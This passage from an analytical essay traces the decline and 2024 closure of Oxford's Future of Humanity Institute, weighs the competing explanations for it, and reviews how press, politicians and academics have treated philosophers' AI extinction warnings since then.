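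McGoey's Jacobin essay, *Elite Universities Gave Us Effective Altruism, the Dumbest Idea of the Century*, blames arrogance and naivety at elite institutions, together with money from men like Bankman-Fried, for what it calls reactionary and often racist defences of inequality. McGoey also finds the name "Future of Humanity Institute" grandiose even for Oxford. The problem, on this view, was the university's own culture, which encouraged a few philosophers to think they could speak for humanity, and not that the university lent its good name to an unworthy institute.

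That culture may well have given FHI's members confidence. But academics at the elite universities that housed effective altruism disagreed about its merits. The same universities employed Thorstad and many of the movement's other critics, and a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that Oxford's philosophers rarely showed much interest or pride in the movement.

### Guilt by affiliation

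An argument does not become unsound because its author wrote something racist or took money from a thief. The Centre for Effective Altruism publicly condemned Bostrom's words within days, and many people who fear AI have no connection with transhumanism or FTX. But someone who cannot assess the argument, and who believed it mainly because Bostrom seemed wise, has a reason to trust him somewhat less. The email and the apology he wrote at 49 are some evidence about his judgement, though the email is poor evidence about his understanding of AI.

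The Oxford name helped to make the email news. Bostrom recalled that the Extropians' list had contained large quantities of offensive material, most of which newspapers never reported. The headline in *The Daily Beast* began "Top Oxford Philosopher", and the one in the student newspaper The Oxford Blue, *Investigation launched into Oxford don's racist email*, left out his name. A summary by EdCentral opened with "An Oxford academic". After the FTX collapse, *Forbes* had similarly identified MacAskill in a headline about donations to charities "Tied to an Oxford Professor". Tabloids had used the label in the same way when they reported an Oxford boffin's fears about robots. Bostrom's bestseller would probably have made the email a story anyway, and *Vice* mentioned AI and longtermism in its headline instead of the university.

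Bostrom's employment at Oxford made a bigger difference. An independent writer who had written the same email would have faced criticism and perhaps lost some donors, but no one could have suspended him or kept him from his colleagues. Oxford had students to protect and rules to apply, so it had to respond even though Bostrom had written the email years before it hired him. But an independent writer could not have obtained an official finding in his favour.

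The damage did not reach everyone at Oxford who warned about AI. Osborne and Cohen gave evidence to MPs only sixteen days after Bostrom's apology, and nobody in their session mentioned him.

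## The closure of April 2024 and the explanations for it

By the time Bostrom's 1996 email became public, the Future of Humanity Institute had been shrinking for about two years. Its staff could no longer recruit or raise money freely, and some of them already thought it was dying. Most of the evidence about what went wrong comes from the staff, who have since given several explanations. Oxford has said very little. Chris Timpson, who became chair of the Faculty of Philosophy in 2018, declined to speak to Ough, and the university answered a detailed list of questions with a statement it had already published.

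### Growth and decline

The institute grew fastest after Open Philanthropy became its main funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was more than ten times what the Oxford Martin School had given between 2006 and 2012. According to Sandberg, the donation behind it was the largest in the Faculty's history at the time. The money came with few restrictions, so the institute no longer had to choose projects to suit academic funders.

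In 2018 the institute started the Research Scholars Programme, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which gave young researchers two years to explore. The institute also began funding doctoral students from across the university. Including Allan Dafoe's governance team and a group working on biological risks, it had grown to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic.

In 2019, some of the staff listed possible existential risks to the institute itself in a shared document, and many of them suggested administrative obstacles, including a hiring freeze. A freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020. The Faculty sometimes relaxed it after negotiation, but a large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent.

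The governance team left Oxford in 2021, and Cotton-Barratt resigned that August. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations roles, left in June 2022, by which time staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. The Faculty replaced her with an administrator who worked a fraction of her hours. The institute also lost the ability to update its website that year.

The freeze did so much damage partly because of the institute's own employment policy. Sandberg explains that it was almost impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, so the institute gave people contracts of two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent of them. Suppose that 40 people have three-year contracts with staggered end dates, and that nobody new arrives. After three years, every original contract has run out, and the number of people left is

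$$0.3\times 40=12.$$

The real institute also had long-serving senior researchers, and it lost the governance team for other reasons. But the calculation shows how a freeze could empty it without the Faculty dismissing anyone. In a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg writes that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, that it was closing and that he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April, and Bostrom left Oxford. Toby Ord took the remaining staff and some friends to a pub for what they now call the institute's wake, gave a eulogy, and then posted the closing statement online.

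### What the university said

Oxford gave the press two short statements. It sent one to the philosophy news site Daily Nous and the student newspaper Cherwell. Daily Nous added it to *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* (2024) two days after the closure, and Cherwell printed most of it. The other appeared in the Oxford Times, and the university later sent it to Ough.

| | "Difficult decision" statement | "Best structures" statement |
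|---|---|---|
| Reason for closing | None | The university regularly considers the "best structures" for its research |
| The institute's work | An "important contribution to the study of the future of humanity" | An "important contribution to this emerging field" |
| The researchers | Thanks and recognition | No mention |
| The subject's future | Others at Oxford are likely to continue | Others at Oxford are likely to continue |

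In both statements the university treated the future of humanity as a proper subject for research and expected its own academics to continue studying it. It did not say whether the institute's papers were good or whether its warnings about AI were sound. "Important contribution" could refer to influence as easily as to quality, and universities commonly thank the staff of centres they close, so the praise is a weak endorsement.

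The lack of criticism is slightly more informative. Oxford had publicly condemned Bostrom's email in very strong terms the year before, so it could distance itself from him when it wanted to. In April 2024 it did not say that the research no longer met its standards or that it had doubts about longtermism, though it may have just wanted to avoid an argument.

Bostrom says the university gave him a more specific reason, that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. Ough reports that Oxford has not contradicted this. Sandberg's report partly supports this explanation, since he attributes the unspent grant to the Faculty's limited capacity for hiring as well as to the freeze.

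But the institute was far smaller in late 2023 than it had been in 2019, and presumably needed less administration. A lack of capacity therefore explains the freeze better than it explains the closure. The Faculty may have been counting the effort of a long quarrel as well as ordinary paperwork, or expecting the institute to grow again if it lifted the freeze.

### Death by bureaucracy

Bostrom told *The Guardian* that a "pressure to conform" had built up and that the result was "death by bureaucracy". Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation". An administrator at the institute invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

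The pandemic provided a more serious example. Jan Kulveit had led the institute's project to forecast the spread of COVID-19 during the first wave, and wanted to expand it to provide medium-range forecasts for the whole world, including warnings of a possible second wave. A donor offered to pay, but the expansion never happened because the university would have found it too difficult to accept the money, some of which would have gone to software engineers outside Oxford. Kulveit told Ough that academic grants work on a different timescale from a crisis, and worried that this would also be a problem for other risks the institute studied.

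These stories are good evidence that Oxford was slow. Many of the staff also believed that the Faculty was deliberately using its rules to stop their work. Bostrom described the new procedures of 2019 and 2020 as attempts "to throw sand into the gears", and every former staff member Ough spoke to thought that the freeze and related measures were meant to throttle the institute. Several dated the decline in relations to Timpson's arrival as chair. But the staff had to guess at the motive from what the measures did, and their accounts of it were not independent, because they had discussed the same grievances with each other for years.

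The Global Priorities Institute kept hiring, so the Faculty's ordinary rules cannot have made such work impossible, although the Faculty may have applied them more strictly to Bostrom's institute. At least one academic with links to the Faculty sympathised with Bostrom's institute, telling Ough that it was either amusing or terrifying that paperwork had ended such a team.

### The institute's own mistakes

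Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the institute's administrator before he went to Cambridge, wrote on an effective altruism forum that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative" while he worked for it. He left years before the freeze, so the difficulties began before Timpson became chair.

The offences Ough describes were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without completing risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the Faculty to pay the monthly bill. None of this would justify closing a research institute, but a Faculty that repeatedly had to clear up such things might well start to doubt whether it could trust the same people with a £13.3 million grant.

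Cotton-Barratt made a more serious complaint in his resignation letter of August 2021, which he addressed to Bostrom and shared with the staff and some of the institute's allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but said that Bostrom delegated badly, disliked putting effort into communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Singh's recollections fit this description. In five years, some of them spent as Bostrom's executive assistant, she knocked on his office door only seven or eight times, because she thought an interruption would ruin his day.

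The letter somehow reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom called it well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", and estimated that it set the institute back administratively by about a year. The freeze was already in place, so the letter cannot have caused it. It is still valuable evidence, because Cotton-Barratt knew the institute well, hoped to improve it, and wrote before anyone needed to explain its closure.

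In his final report, Sandberg blames the Faculty but also includes a section called "Where we failed". He writes that the institute invested too little in university politics and social ties, and that it made "serious missteps" several times because it misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages. It also kept its informal habits for too long as it grew. Former staff are more credible when they admit such faults than when they blame others, because the admissions don't benefit them.

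The institute also tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor, who runs the university, to give the institute more autonomy. The attempt failed, and staff told Ough that it "did not go down well". From the Faculty's point of view, the donor of its largest gift was asking its superiors to loosen its control over how the recipients behaved. The institute's reputation with donors and politicians helped little, because none of them controlled its contracts.

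Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, told Ough that Bostrom had led autocratically and overridden signs of trouble. She thought his stubbornness was good in a philosopher but bad in the head of an institute that had to deal with politics.

### Different ideas of good work

Even a tactful director might have struggled, because the Faculty and the institute wanted different things from their researchers. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

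The institute and the Faculty also disagreed about whom to employ. Bostrom caricatured the Faculty as hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them 40 years later with someone else to teach it. He wanted to recruit quickly for whatever question seemed most important at the time. By the end most of the institute's researchers were not philosophers, yet Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to arrange a senior post for anyone whose discipline belonged to another faculty. The institute also could not hire people without a conventional academic background, such as a postdoctoral post at an elite university. Sandberg adds that this sometimes prevented it from hiring people from under-represented groups.

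The Faculty had reasons for caution. A department of philosophers is poorly placed to judge a biologist or a machine learning engineer, and the Faculty also had to consider what would happen to 40 people if one American donor lost interest.

Members of the institute had another reason to find delay intolerable. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that the future could contain so many happy lives that any delay in reaching it wastes an astronomical amount of value. Someone who believes this, or who expects a pandemic or a dangerous AI system soon, will see a slow committee as more than an inconvenience, but a Faculty administrator who does not share the belief will think this colleague is just impatient.

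Sandberg's personal post compares Oxford to a coral reef, a hard structure with nooks where colourful fish can hide, and the institute to a fish that outgrew its nook. This explains the timing fairly well, since the institute was eccentric from the beginning but its worst trouble came after it had expanded to about 40 people. Open Philanthropy's grants probably made the mismatch worse, because they removed much of the pressure to produce the conventional papers that the Faculty valued.

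A don from another department told Ough that Oxford's philosophers did not seem to have "much regard" for the institute. If so, the closure may partly reflect a low opinion of its work as philosophy. But this is one outsider's impression, and philosophers who think a group publishes too little in good journals need not think its warnings are false. Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a new lab in the same Faculty, with different staff, for "big-picture thinking" about AI.

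### Did the scandals close it?

The freeze began about two years before either scandal, so neither can explain it. The scandals could still have influenced the Faculty's decision to let the remaining contracts lapse, which it made in late 2023, only months after the university had cleared Bostrom.

Bostrom says the university denied that the email played any part. That may well be true, but Oxford would have had good reason to deny it anyway, because closing his institute over the email just after finding his apology for it sincere would have seemed like punishing him after clearing him. The denial, as Bostrom reports it, also covers only the email and not the embarrassment over FTX.

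The scandals probably hurt the institute mainly by making a rescue less likely. Bostrom's suspension kept him away when the institute needed a negotiator, and any other part of Oxford that considered taking it in would have had to explain why. No one from another department has said publicly that this put them off, so this is a guess.

Ord said in his eulogy that the institute's death had been "over-determined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Differing standards for good work and the institute's neglect of its hosts best explain why the Faculty lost patience. The freeze and the short contracts explain how the institute shrank. Deliberate hostility is possible, but the known events can be explained without it. The institute might have closed even if nobody had found the email.

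### Why the staff stayed

The obvious response to a hostile host was to leave, as the governance team had done. Senior staff discussed several ways out:

- Bostrom could have continued to direct the research while a chief executive took over the management.
- One of Oxford's colleges, which are largely self-governing, could have taken the institute in.
- The institute could have moved to the Faculty of Physics.
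- It could have left the university altogether.

None of these happened. The talks with Physics seem to have gone furthest, and staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the transfer, though Ough reports no proof of this. The Faculty said it had no capacity to manage the institute, and the transfer would have relieved it of that work, so lack of capacity alone would be a poor explanation for blocking it. But Physics may also have had doubts. By 2026 Oxford's physicists were hosting a discussion programme called Technology, Computation and Superintelligence, with Sandberg as its research lead and Ord among its affiliates.

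Becoming independent did not require another department's consent, but Ough says the staff were reluctant to do it because they valued their association with Oxford. They still valued it when it was losing them recruits, donations and possibly their jobs, which is some of the clearest evidence of how much the affiliation mattered to them. It does not show that they were right, and the governance team had still raised millions after leaving.

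Sandberg calls Oxford a nice and prestigious place to work, but says there are others like it and that he stayed mainly for the institute's mixture of serious questions and intellectual play. That mixture depended on particular colleagues staying together. Moving everyone at once would have been difficult, and those who left one by one would have lost what they most enjoyed.

Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. The institute would then have left or closed when its staff was at its largest and much of its biggest grant was unspent. He heard about the 2024 closure while working on a book in an Alpine chalet, and says it came as a relief.

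### How the closure was reported

*The Guardian* published two articles that spring. The first was headlined "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher". Ough complains that the article played up a single donation by Musk and retold the scandals of effective altruism. The second, published on 28 April, was a longer piece about the institute's "toxic and contested legacy", and its headline quoted Émile Torres's phrase "eugenics on steroids".

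The Oxford Times also mentioned Musk in its opening, which said that the university had closed an institute "which previously received funding from Elon Musk". Further down, it explained that the institute had received part of a £1 million grant in 2015. Even if Musk had funded the whole grant and the institute had kept all of it, it would have been less than 7 per cent of the £14.9 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2017 and 2018. Musk was much more famous than Open Philanthropy, and by 2024 he was also much more controversial than he had been when Oxford put his name in its own headline.

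Cherwell's headline put Torres's charge of eugenics beside the news of the closure, which suggested a connection that the article did not establish. The article began with Bostrom's and Sandberg's explanations, then described the email and FTX as earlier controversies, and quoted a university spokesperson who mentioned neither.

Other outlets relied on the institute's account. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* credited the institute with teaching the world to fear such risks, and quoted its closing statement on the "administrative headwinds". The Decoder, a technology news site, reported Sandberg's complaints about bureaucracy under the subheading "Existential risk: university politics". Daily Nous was the most careful. It said the reasons for the freeze were not public and might involve staff, administration, funding priorities, dissatisfaction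 with the research or something else, and it asked readers not to speculate in the comments.

Readers of online forums for effective altruists and AI safety researchers speculated about the closure. One thought it was inevitable once the university had banned fundraising and hiring. Another had heard that the trouble came from the institute's plans to hire many junior people, and a third replied that this was only a small part of the story. One joked that in a thousand years people might remember Oxford only because the institute had been there. Most of these comments came from sympathisers passing on second-hand information, so they are better evidence of the institute's reputation among its admirers than of the Faculty's reasons.

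The harshest criticism of the institute's ideas came from the bioethics blog Biopolitical Times, which reported the closure beneath a crossed-out picture of the institute's logo. It described effective altruism, longtermism, transhumanism and genetic enhancement as "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies". Such critics had formed their opinions long before April 2024, from the institute's writings, the email and the links to FTX. They could reasonably welcome the closure, but they had no evidence that Oxford closed the institute because it agreed with them.

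People who knew the field disagreed about the quality of the research. Cremer told Ough that much of it was poor and might even have harmed efforts to understand global risk, because it treated AI, disease and climate change as separate dangers and paid too little attention to the institutions that produce them. Seth Baum, who works at another institute that studies global catastrophes, thought that Bostrom and his colleagues had backed up their fame with serious research, although he considered their picture of a single AI taking over the world outdated. Sandberg suggested that the members may have come to share a view of the future that needed "more constant challenge".

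## The standing of philosophers' AI warnings since the closure

Nobody seems to have measured whether the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute made people less inclined to believe philosophers who warn about AI. There is no known survey on the question, and no known citation count or press study that isolates the closure's effect. The available evidence is indirect and includes how journalists describe Bostrom, whom reporters and politicians now quote about extinction, and what academics write about the subject.

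### Why a before-and-after count would mislead

Comparing how often newspapers quoted Oxford philosophers about AI before and after April 2024 would not isolate the effect of the closure, because AI itself changed enormously over the same years. Someone who found *Superintelligence* far-fetched in 2014 may take it more seriously now because of what machines can do, whatever they think of Oxford. An undated profile in The Spectator Australia claims that the worlds of philosophy and AI have "rapidly come round to Bostrom's way of thinking". Bostrom told the magazine that when he began the book, hardly anyone was thinking about these issues except science fiction authors and "a couple of random people on the internet". He said all the leading AI companies now have safety teams.

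A comparison group would help. Suppose that newspapers quoted Oxford philosophers about AI 100 times in the year before the closure and 150 times in the year after it, so that the closure appears to have done no harm. Suppose they also quoted similar philosophers at other universities 100 times before and 200 times after. (All these figures are invented.) If the Oxford group would otherwise have kept pace with the others, the closure cost it

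$$1-\frac{150/100}{200/100}=25\%$$

of the coverage it would have had, even though its coverage grew.

Similar philosophers would be hard to find for comparison. Few people work on the subject, and those at Cambridge shared grants and colleagues with Oxford, so the closure may have affected their reputations too. The FTX collapse and Bostrom's email both became news in the year and a half before the closure, and a careless researcher would attribute the damage they did to the closure. Bostrom, the best-known member of the Oxford group, has also changed his message.

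### Bostrom after Oxford

Bostrom founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative and directs its research on macrostrategy, the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term future. The initiative was registered as a company in August 2023, the month Oxford finished investigating his email and eight months before his institute closed. He still gets invitations to speak. The World Science Festival lists him in a programme in 2009, when he was at Oxford, and in another on 17 April 2026, just over two years after the closure.

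Bostrom's most discussed recent work, the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), surprised many readers. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist, who will all die eventually if nothing changes but might live much longer if a superintelligence transformed medicine. Bostrom concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. On many assumptions, the best plan would be to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

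A much simpler model than Bostrom's shows where this conclusion comes from. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if developers launch a superintelligence now, *p*′ the chance if they wait a year, and *d* the fraction of people who die during that year. Assume that everyone alive at a successful launch gains the same very long life. Waiting is then better for people now alive if

$$(1-d)(1-p')>1-p.$$

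About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, so *d* is about 0.0075. If the risk now is 20 per cent, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it brings the risk below about 19.4 per cent. A year of fast progress on safety would easily justify the delay, but once progress lowers the risk by less than about 0.6 percentage points a year, more waiting would lose more lives than it saved.

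The answer changes if future generations count as well. People who die during a year's delay are a tiny fraction of everyone who might ever live, so almost any reduction in risk would justify waiting. Bostrom took this impersonal view at the end of *Superintelligence*, where he named reducing existential risk as the principal moral priority. He has not clearly abandoned it. When he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. He said he had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but had put it off for future work that might never get done. Some readers complained that he should have been more prominent in stating so important an assumption as counting only existing people. Others pointed out that it is in the subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People".

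Shorter accounts of the paper tended to lose the qualification, although Marginal Revolution's blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) reproduced Bostrom's abstract, including the restriction to existing people. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) described "a striking evolution in his thinking". By May, the podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI was advertising an episode, *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), on why he thinks people should keep building AI "even at the risk of annihilation". Christian covered Bostrom's views for the news site Futurism in *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*, a headline that continued "We Have to Take". People who fear AI may well trust Bostrom less in 2026 than they did in 2014, but this paper would explain that better than a decision by Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy.

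Bostrom had sounded fairly hopeful before the paper came out. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, quotes him as telling a London newspaper that "the goal is full unemployment", because people could flourish without having to work. He still listed serious problems, including how to align AI with human values and stop people from using it for evil. He also wanted humanity to respect the moral status of digital minds, and to ensure that its superintelligence would get along with any that aliens may have built. He told Matthews, in *AI Will Kill 90% of Humans by 2045 Unless We Act Now*, that the discussion of digital minds was roughly where that of alignment had been five or ten years earlier. He seems to expect this fringe subject to slowly become respectable, as the subject of his earlier work did.

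### How journalists describe him now

By early 2021, a philosopher "at the University of Oxford" was the standard description of Bostrom. Ten later pieces give some idea of what has replaced it. Besides the five recent articles, posts and podcasts above that introduce him to readers, they include:

- an interview in the Kurdish press, Gulan Media's *Frontier AI Models Are Starting to Become Situationally Aware*
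- an article by Coda Story about a petition against superintelligence
- an essay in the British magazine *Prospect* by the science writer Philip Ball, Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*
- an undated conversation, Raskin, in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*
- a new introduction by the writer Alex to a profile of Bostrom from 2014

| Source | Date | Description of Bostrom | Tie to Oxford |
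|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Sibai | September 2025 | "Former Oxford professor" | Past |
| Alex | 2025 | "Swedish philosopher" | None |
| Coda Story | Late 2025 | Philosopher and author | None |
| Gulan Media | By February 2026 | Professor, and "a founding director" of the institute at Oxford | Present |
| Marginal Revolution | February 2026 | Name only | None |
| Mindplex | February 2026 | Author of *Superintelligence* | None |
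| The Most Interesting Thing in AI | May 2026 | Philosopher | None |
| Christian | May 2026 | "At Oxford" in 2003 | Past |
| Ball | October 2026 | "The philosopher" | None |
| Raskin | Undated | "A philosopher" | None |

These ten descriptions are illustrations, not a sample. Seven mention no university. Only Al-Sibai's mentions the closure, in the same sentence as the racist email. Gulan Media's uses the present tense for an institute that no longer exists.

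Alex called Bostrom an "Oxford University professor" in the original profile and a "Swedish philosopher" in the new introduction. The obvious reason is that Bostrom had left Oxford. Journalists could easily have kept the credential, because Bostrom's press page, *Media resources and contact information*, gives his former professorship and the date of the closure. Most of these writers apparently thought that his book, or the word "philosopher", was enough of an introduction. Some were also writing for readers who already knew who he was.

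Articles about Bostrom cover only the cases where somebody decided to write about him. If an editor heard about the closure and chose to interview someone else, there would be no such article to find. Whom journalists have been calling instead is therefore at least as informative as the labels.

### Computer scientists took over in 2023

Computer scientists had become the most prominent people warning about extinction before Oxford closed the institute. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That spring the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a statement asking world leaders to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. In a review of research on existential risk from AI,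 Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) list notable signers of the two documents. The list includes Bostrom but begins with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two computer scientists who helped to create modern AI.

Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and later won a Nobel prize for his work on it. He had an advantage over philosophers because he was warning about a technology he had helped invent. A law professor writing in Undark noticed that many signers of the extinction statement identified themselves as "AI Scientists". The 2023 signers did not have to explain why anyone should listen to them about computers, as Bostrom's supporters had needed to do for a philosopher in 2014.

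In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's warning about "the risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. In October 2024 Bengio became chair of one of the groups drafting the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By the time Bostrom's institute closed, officials who wanted an expert on the danger could turn to famous scientists. Even if the closure lowered their opinion of Oxford's philosophers, it may have made little difference to whom they invited.

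In its farewell statement, the institute described the change as a success. BioEdge's *Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute shuts its doors* quotes it as saying that topics once confined to "the margins of a single philosophy department" now occupied AI companies, government agencies and specialised research centres. The institute was right about where the work had gone but generous about its own influence, since ChatGPT probably did more than any philosopher to interest governments in these topics.

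### The insiders of 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Asked about this estimate on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, Hinton called it "not unreasonable".

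Ball thinks it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off such a frenzy when the claims were old. He points out that Bostrom had made them in 2014, that audiences had treated Stephen Hawking's prophecies with "guru-like gravitas", and that Yudkowsky and Soares had published a book on the subject the year before. Ball suggests that Coxon's posts may have been the final straw for people already uneasy about AI. He also blames an assumption that the people who make a technology must know best.

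That assumption is more reasonable for some of what Coxon said than for the rest. Goldman distinguishes between a field's primary and secondary questions. Whether AI will kill everyone is a primary question, and two jobs at AI companies do not qualify anyone to answer it. What the people building AI believe is a secondary question, and Coxon was in an excellent position to report on it because he had worked with them at two leading companies. No Oxford philosopher had the same experience to draw on. Coxon also gave up a job to speak, which makes him more likely to be sincere, though he could still be wrong.

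The three men's agreement should count for less than three independent opinions. Coxon and Hubinger worked for the same company, and Hinton was commenting on a figure that Hubinger had just made public. Their estimates are also no easier to check than Ord's estimate of one in six.

Editors used Anthropic's name much as they had once used Oxford's. The headline of the Tom's Guide article *How AI 'Could kill us all'* attributes the warning to an "ex-Anthropic researcher" without naming him, as the *Express* had attributed one to an "Oxford boffin".

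Politicians have also begun to rely on the industry's authority. The day before Coxon's announcement, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons. The bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would have the government prohibit the development of superintelligent systems. According to UnHerd (2026), Sobel argued for it partly by saying that the heads of AI companies put the chance of AI ending all human life at 10 to 25 per cent. Five years earlier, Boris Johnson had quoted an Oxford philosopher to warn the United Nations that humanity was in danger. Sobel instead cited the people he wanted to regulate, because their companies would find it harder to dismiss their estimates.

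Sobel had been hearing about AI in Parliament for some time. He is listed as a member in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), a transcript of a hearing that October. The committee also took evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, who urged it to separate "mundane issues" such as privacy and biased algorithms from the existential risks of future systems. Philosophers had raised this concern in an official report in 2014, and the committee could now hear it from someone with a technical background.

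Timandra Harkness, who wrote the *UnHerd* article, was convinced by neither Coxon nor Sobel. She argued that humanity had survived plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs, so even a superintelligence was unlikely to wipe it out. She thought governments should worry more about fragile infrastructure, since a fire at a single electricity substation had closed Heathrow Airport. Her advice about infrastructure is sensible whether or not AI could kill everyone. Her argument from survival is weaker, because a superintelligence, unlike a plague, could plan around people's defences. Harkness mentioned no philosopher on either side.

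### Do extinction warnings serve the industry?

Critics have a new reason to distrust warnings about extinction now that company executives make them. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives to the cigarette executives who met in New York in 1953 and chose to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied that tactic. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives avoid regulation differently, by drawing attention away from present harms with talk of a future catastrophe that only they can prevent.

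Kayser-Bril's main evidence is the timing. In March 2023, when Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, the EU was negotiating its AI Act and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. None of the executives then paused. In a speech that September, von der Leyen warned of extinction, and seconds later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He doubts the executives planned this at a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked.

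The executives' failure to pause fits his theory, but sincere executives in a race would probably keep going too, since a company that stops alone may lose to the others. Kayser-Bril also attributes the extinction statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but the Center for AI Safety published it and collected signatures from scientists as well. The centre also helped draft a Californian bill that would have required companies to test their models for safety and made them liable for harm. The governor rejected it in 2024. Companies looking for a harmless distraction are unlikely to have chosen that bill or Sobel's.

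Kayser-Bril's account cannot explain where the idea came from either. Bostrom defined existential risk more than a decade before OpenAI existed, so executives may have exploited the warning, but they did not invent it. A warning is also not false just because it is convenient for someone. The *Undark* article puts the complaint more carefully. Its author believes that most signers of the statement were sincerely worried, but that market forces also played a part and that a public fixation on extinction could benefit the industry.

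Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) offers a reply from campaigners who dislike the industry as much as Kayser-Bril does. The group has campaigned against the use of AI in surveillance and war. Its director, Evan Greer, said that nobody could really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe them about the danger and demand strict regulation. Greer wanted rules that would hold companies to account for harm already done and prevent future harm. Lennard took the opposite view in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), published in *The Intercept* on the same day. Lennard objected that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

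AlgorithmWatch's own position is closer to Greer's than Kayser-Bril's article might suggest. In a September 2025 position paper, it said that it took long-term risks seriously but did not want superintelligence to dominate the debate when existing systems already needed regulating.

In 2005, philosophers who warned about extinction had to show that they were not cranks, and an Oxford post helped. Because of this dispute, in 2026 they may also have to show that they are not speaking for the AI industry. A university salary should help with that too, although FHI's connection with Musk shows how easily a donor can make them seem less independent.

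### What academics think

The academic audience for these warnings is divided. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. They sorted the papers by vocabulary into safety research, on topics such as deceptive AI and existential risk, and ethics research, on topics such as bias and accountability. By their measure, 83 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same camp, and 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the two.

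The split is less clear than these figures suggest, because just over half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both camps. Still, people in ethics research who already thought that existential risk distracted from injustice may have felt vindicated by the closure, while people in safety research may have blamed Oxford for it. Averaging the two groups' opinions would hide this difference.

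Safety researchers still treat Bostrom as a founder. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to "philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) credits Bostrom's work of 2011 and 2014 with first setting out alignment as an effort to prevent harm, separate from making AI more capable. Safety researchers have not avoided mentioning him since the closure, but these citations don't show how highly they rate his arguments, because researchers often cite a founder out of courtesy.

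The field has meanwhile become more technical, and its authority depends more on experiments than on anyone's name. Navaie argues that its standards have not kept up. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent check of its main claim, such as a replication or an outside audit. Ten papers are very few, but if independent checks were common, at least one should probably have turned up. The upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval is

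$$\frac{1.96^2}{10+1.96^2}\approx 27.8\%,$$

so the practice is unlikely to extend to much more than a quarter of such papers. Outsiders could check much of the newer work, unlike the philosophers' warnings, but apparently few do.

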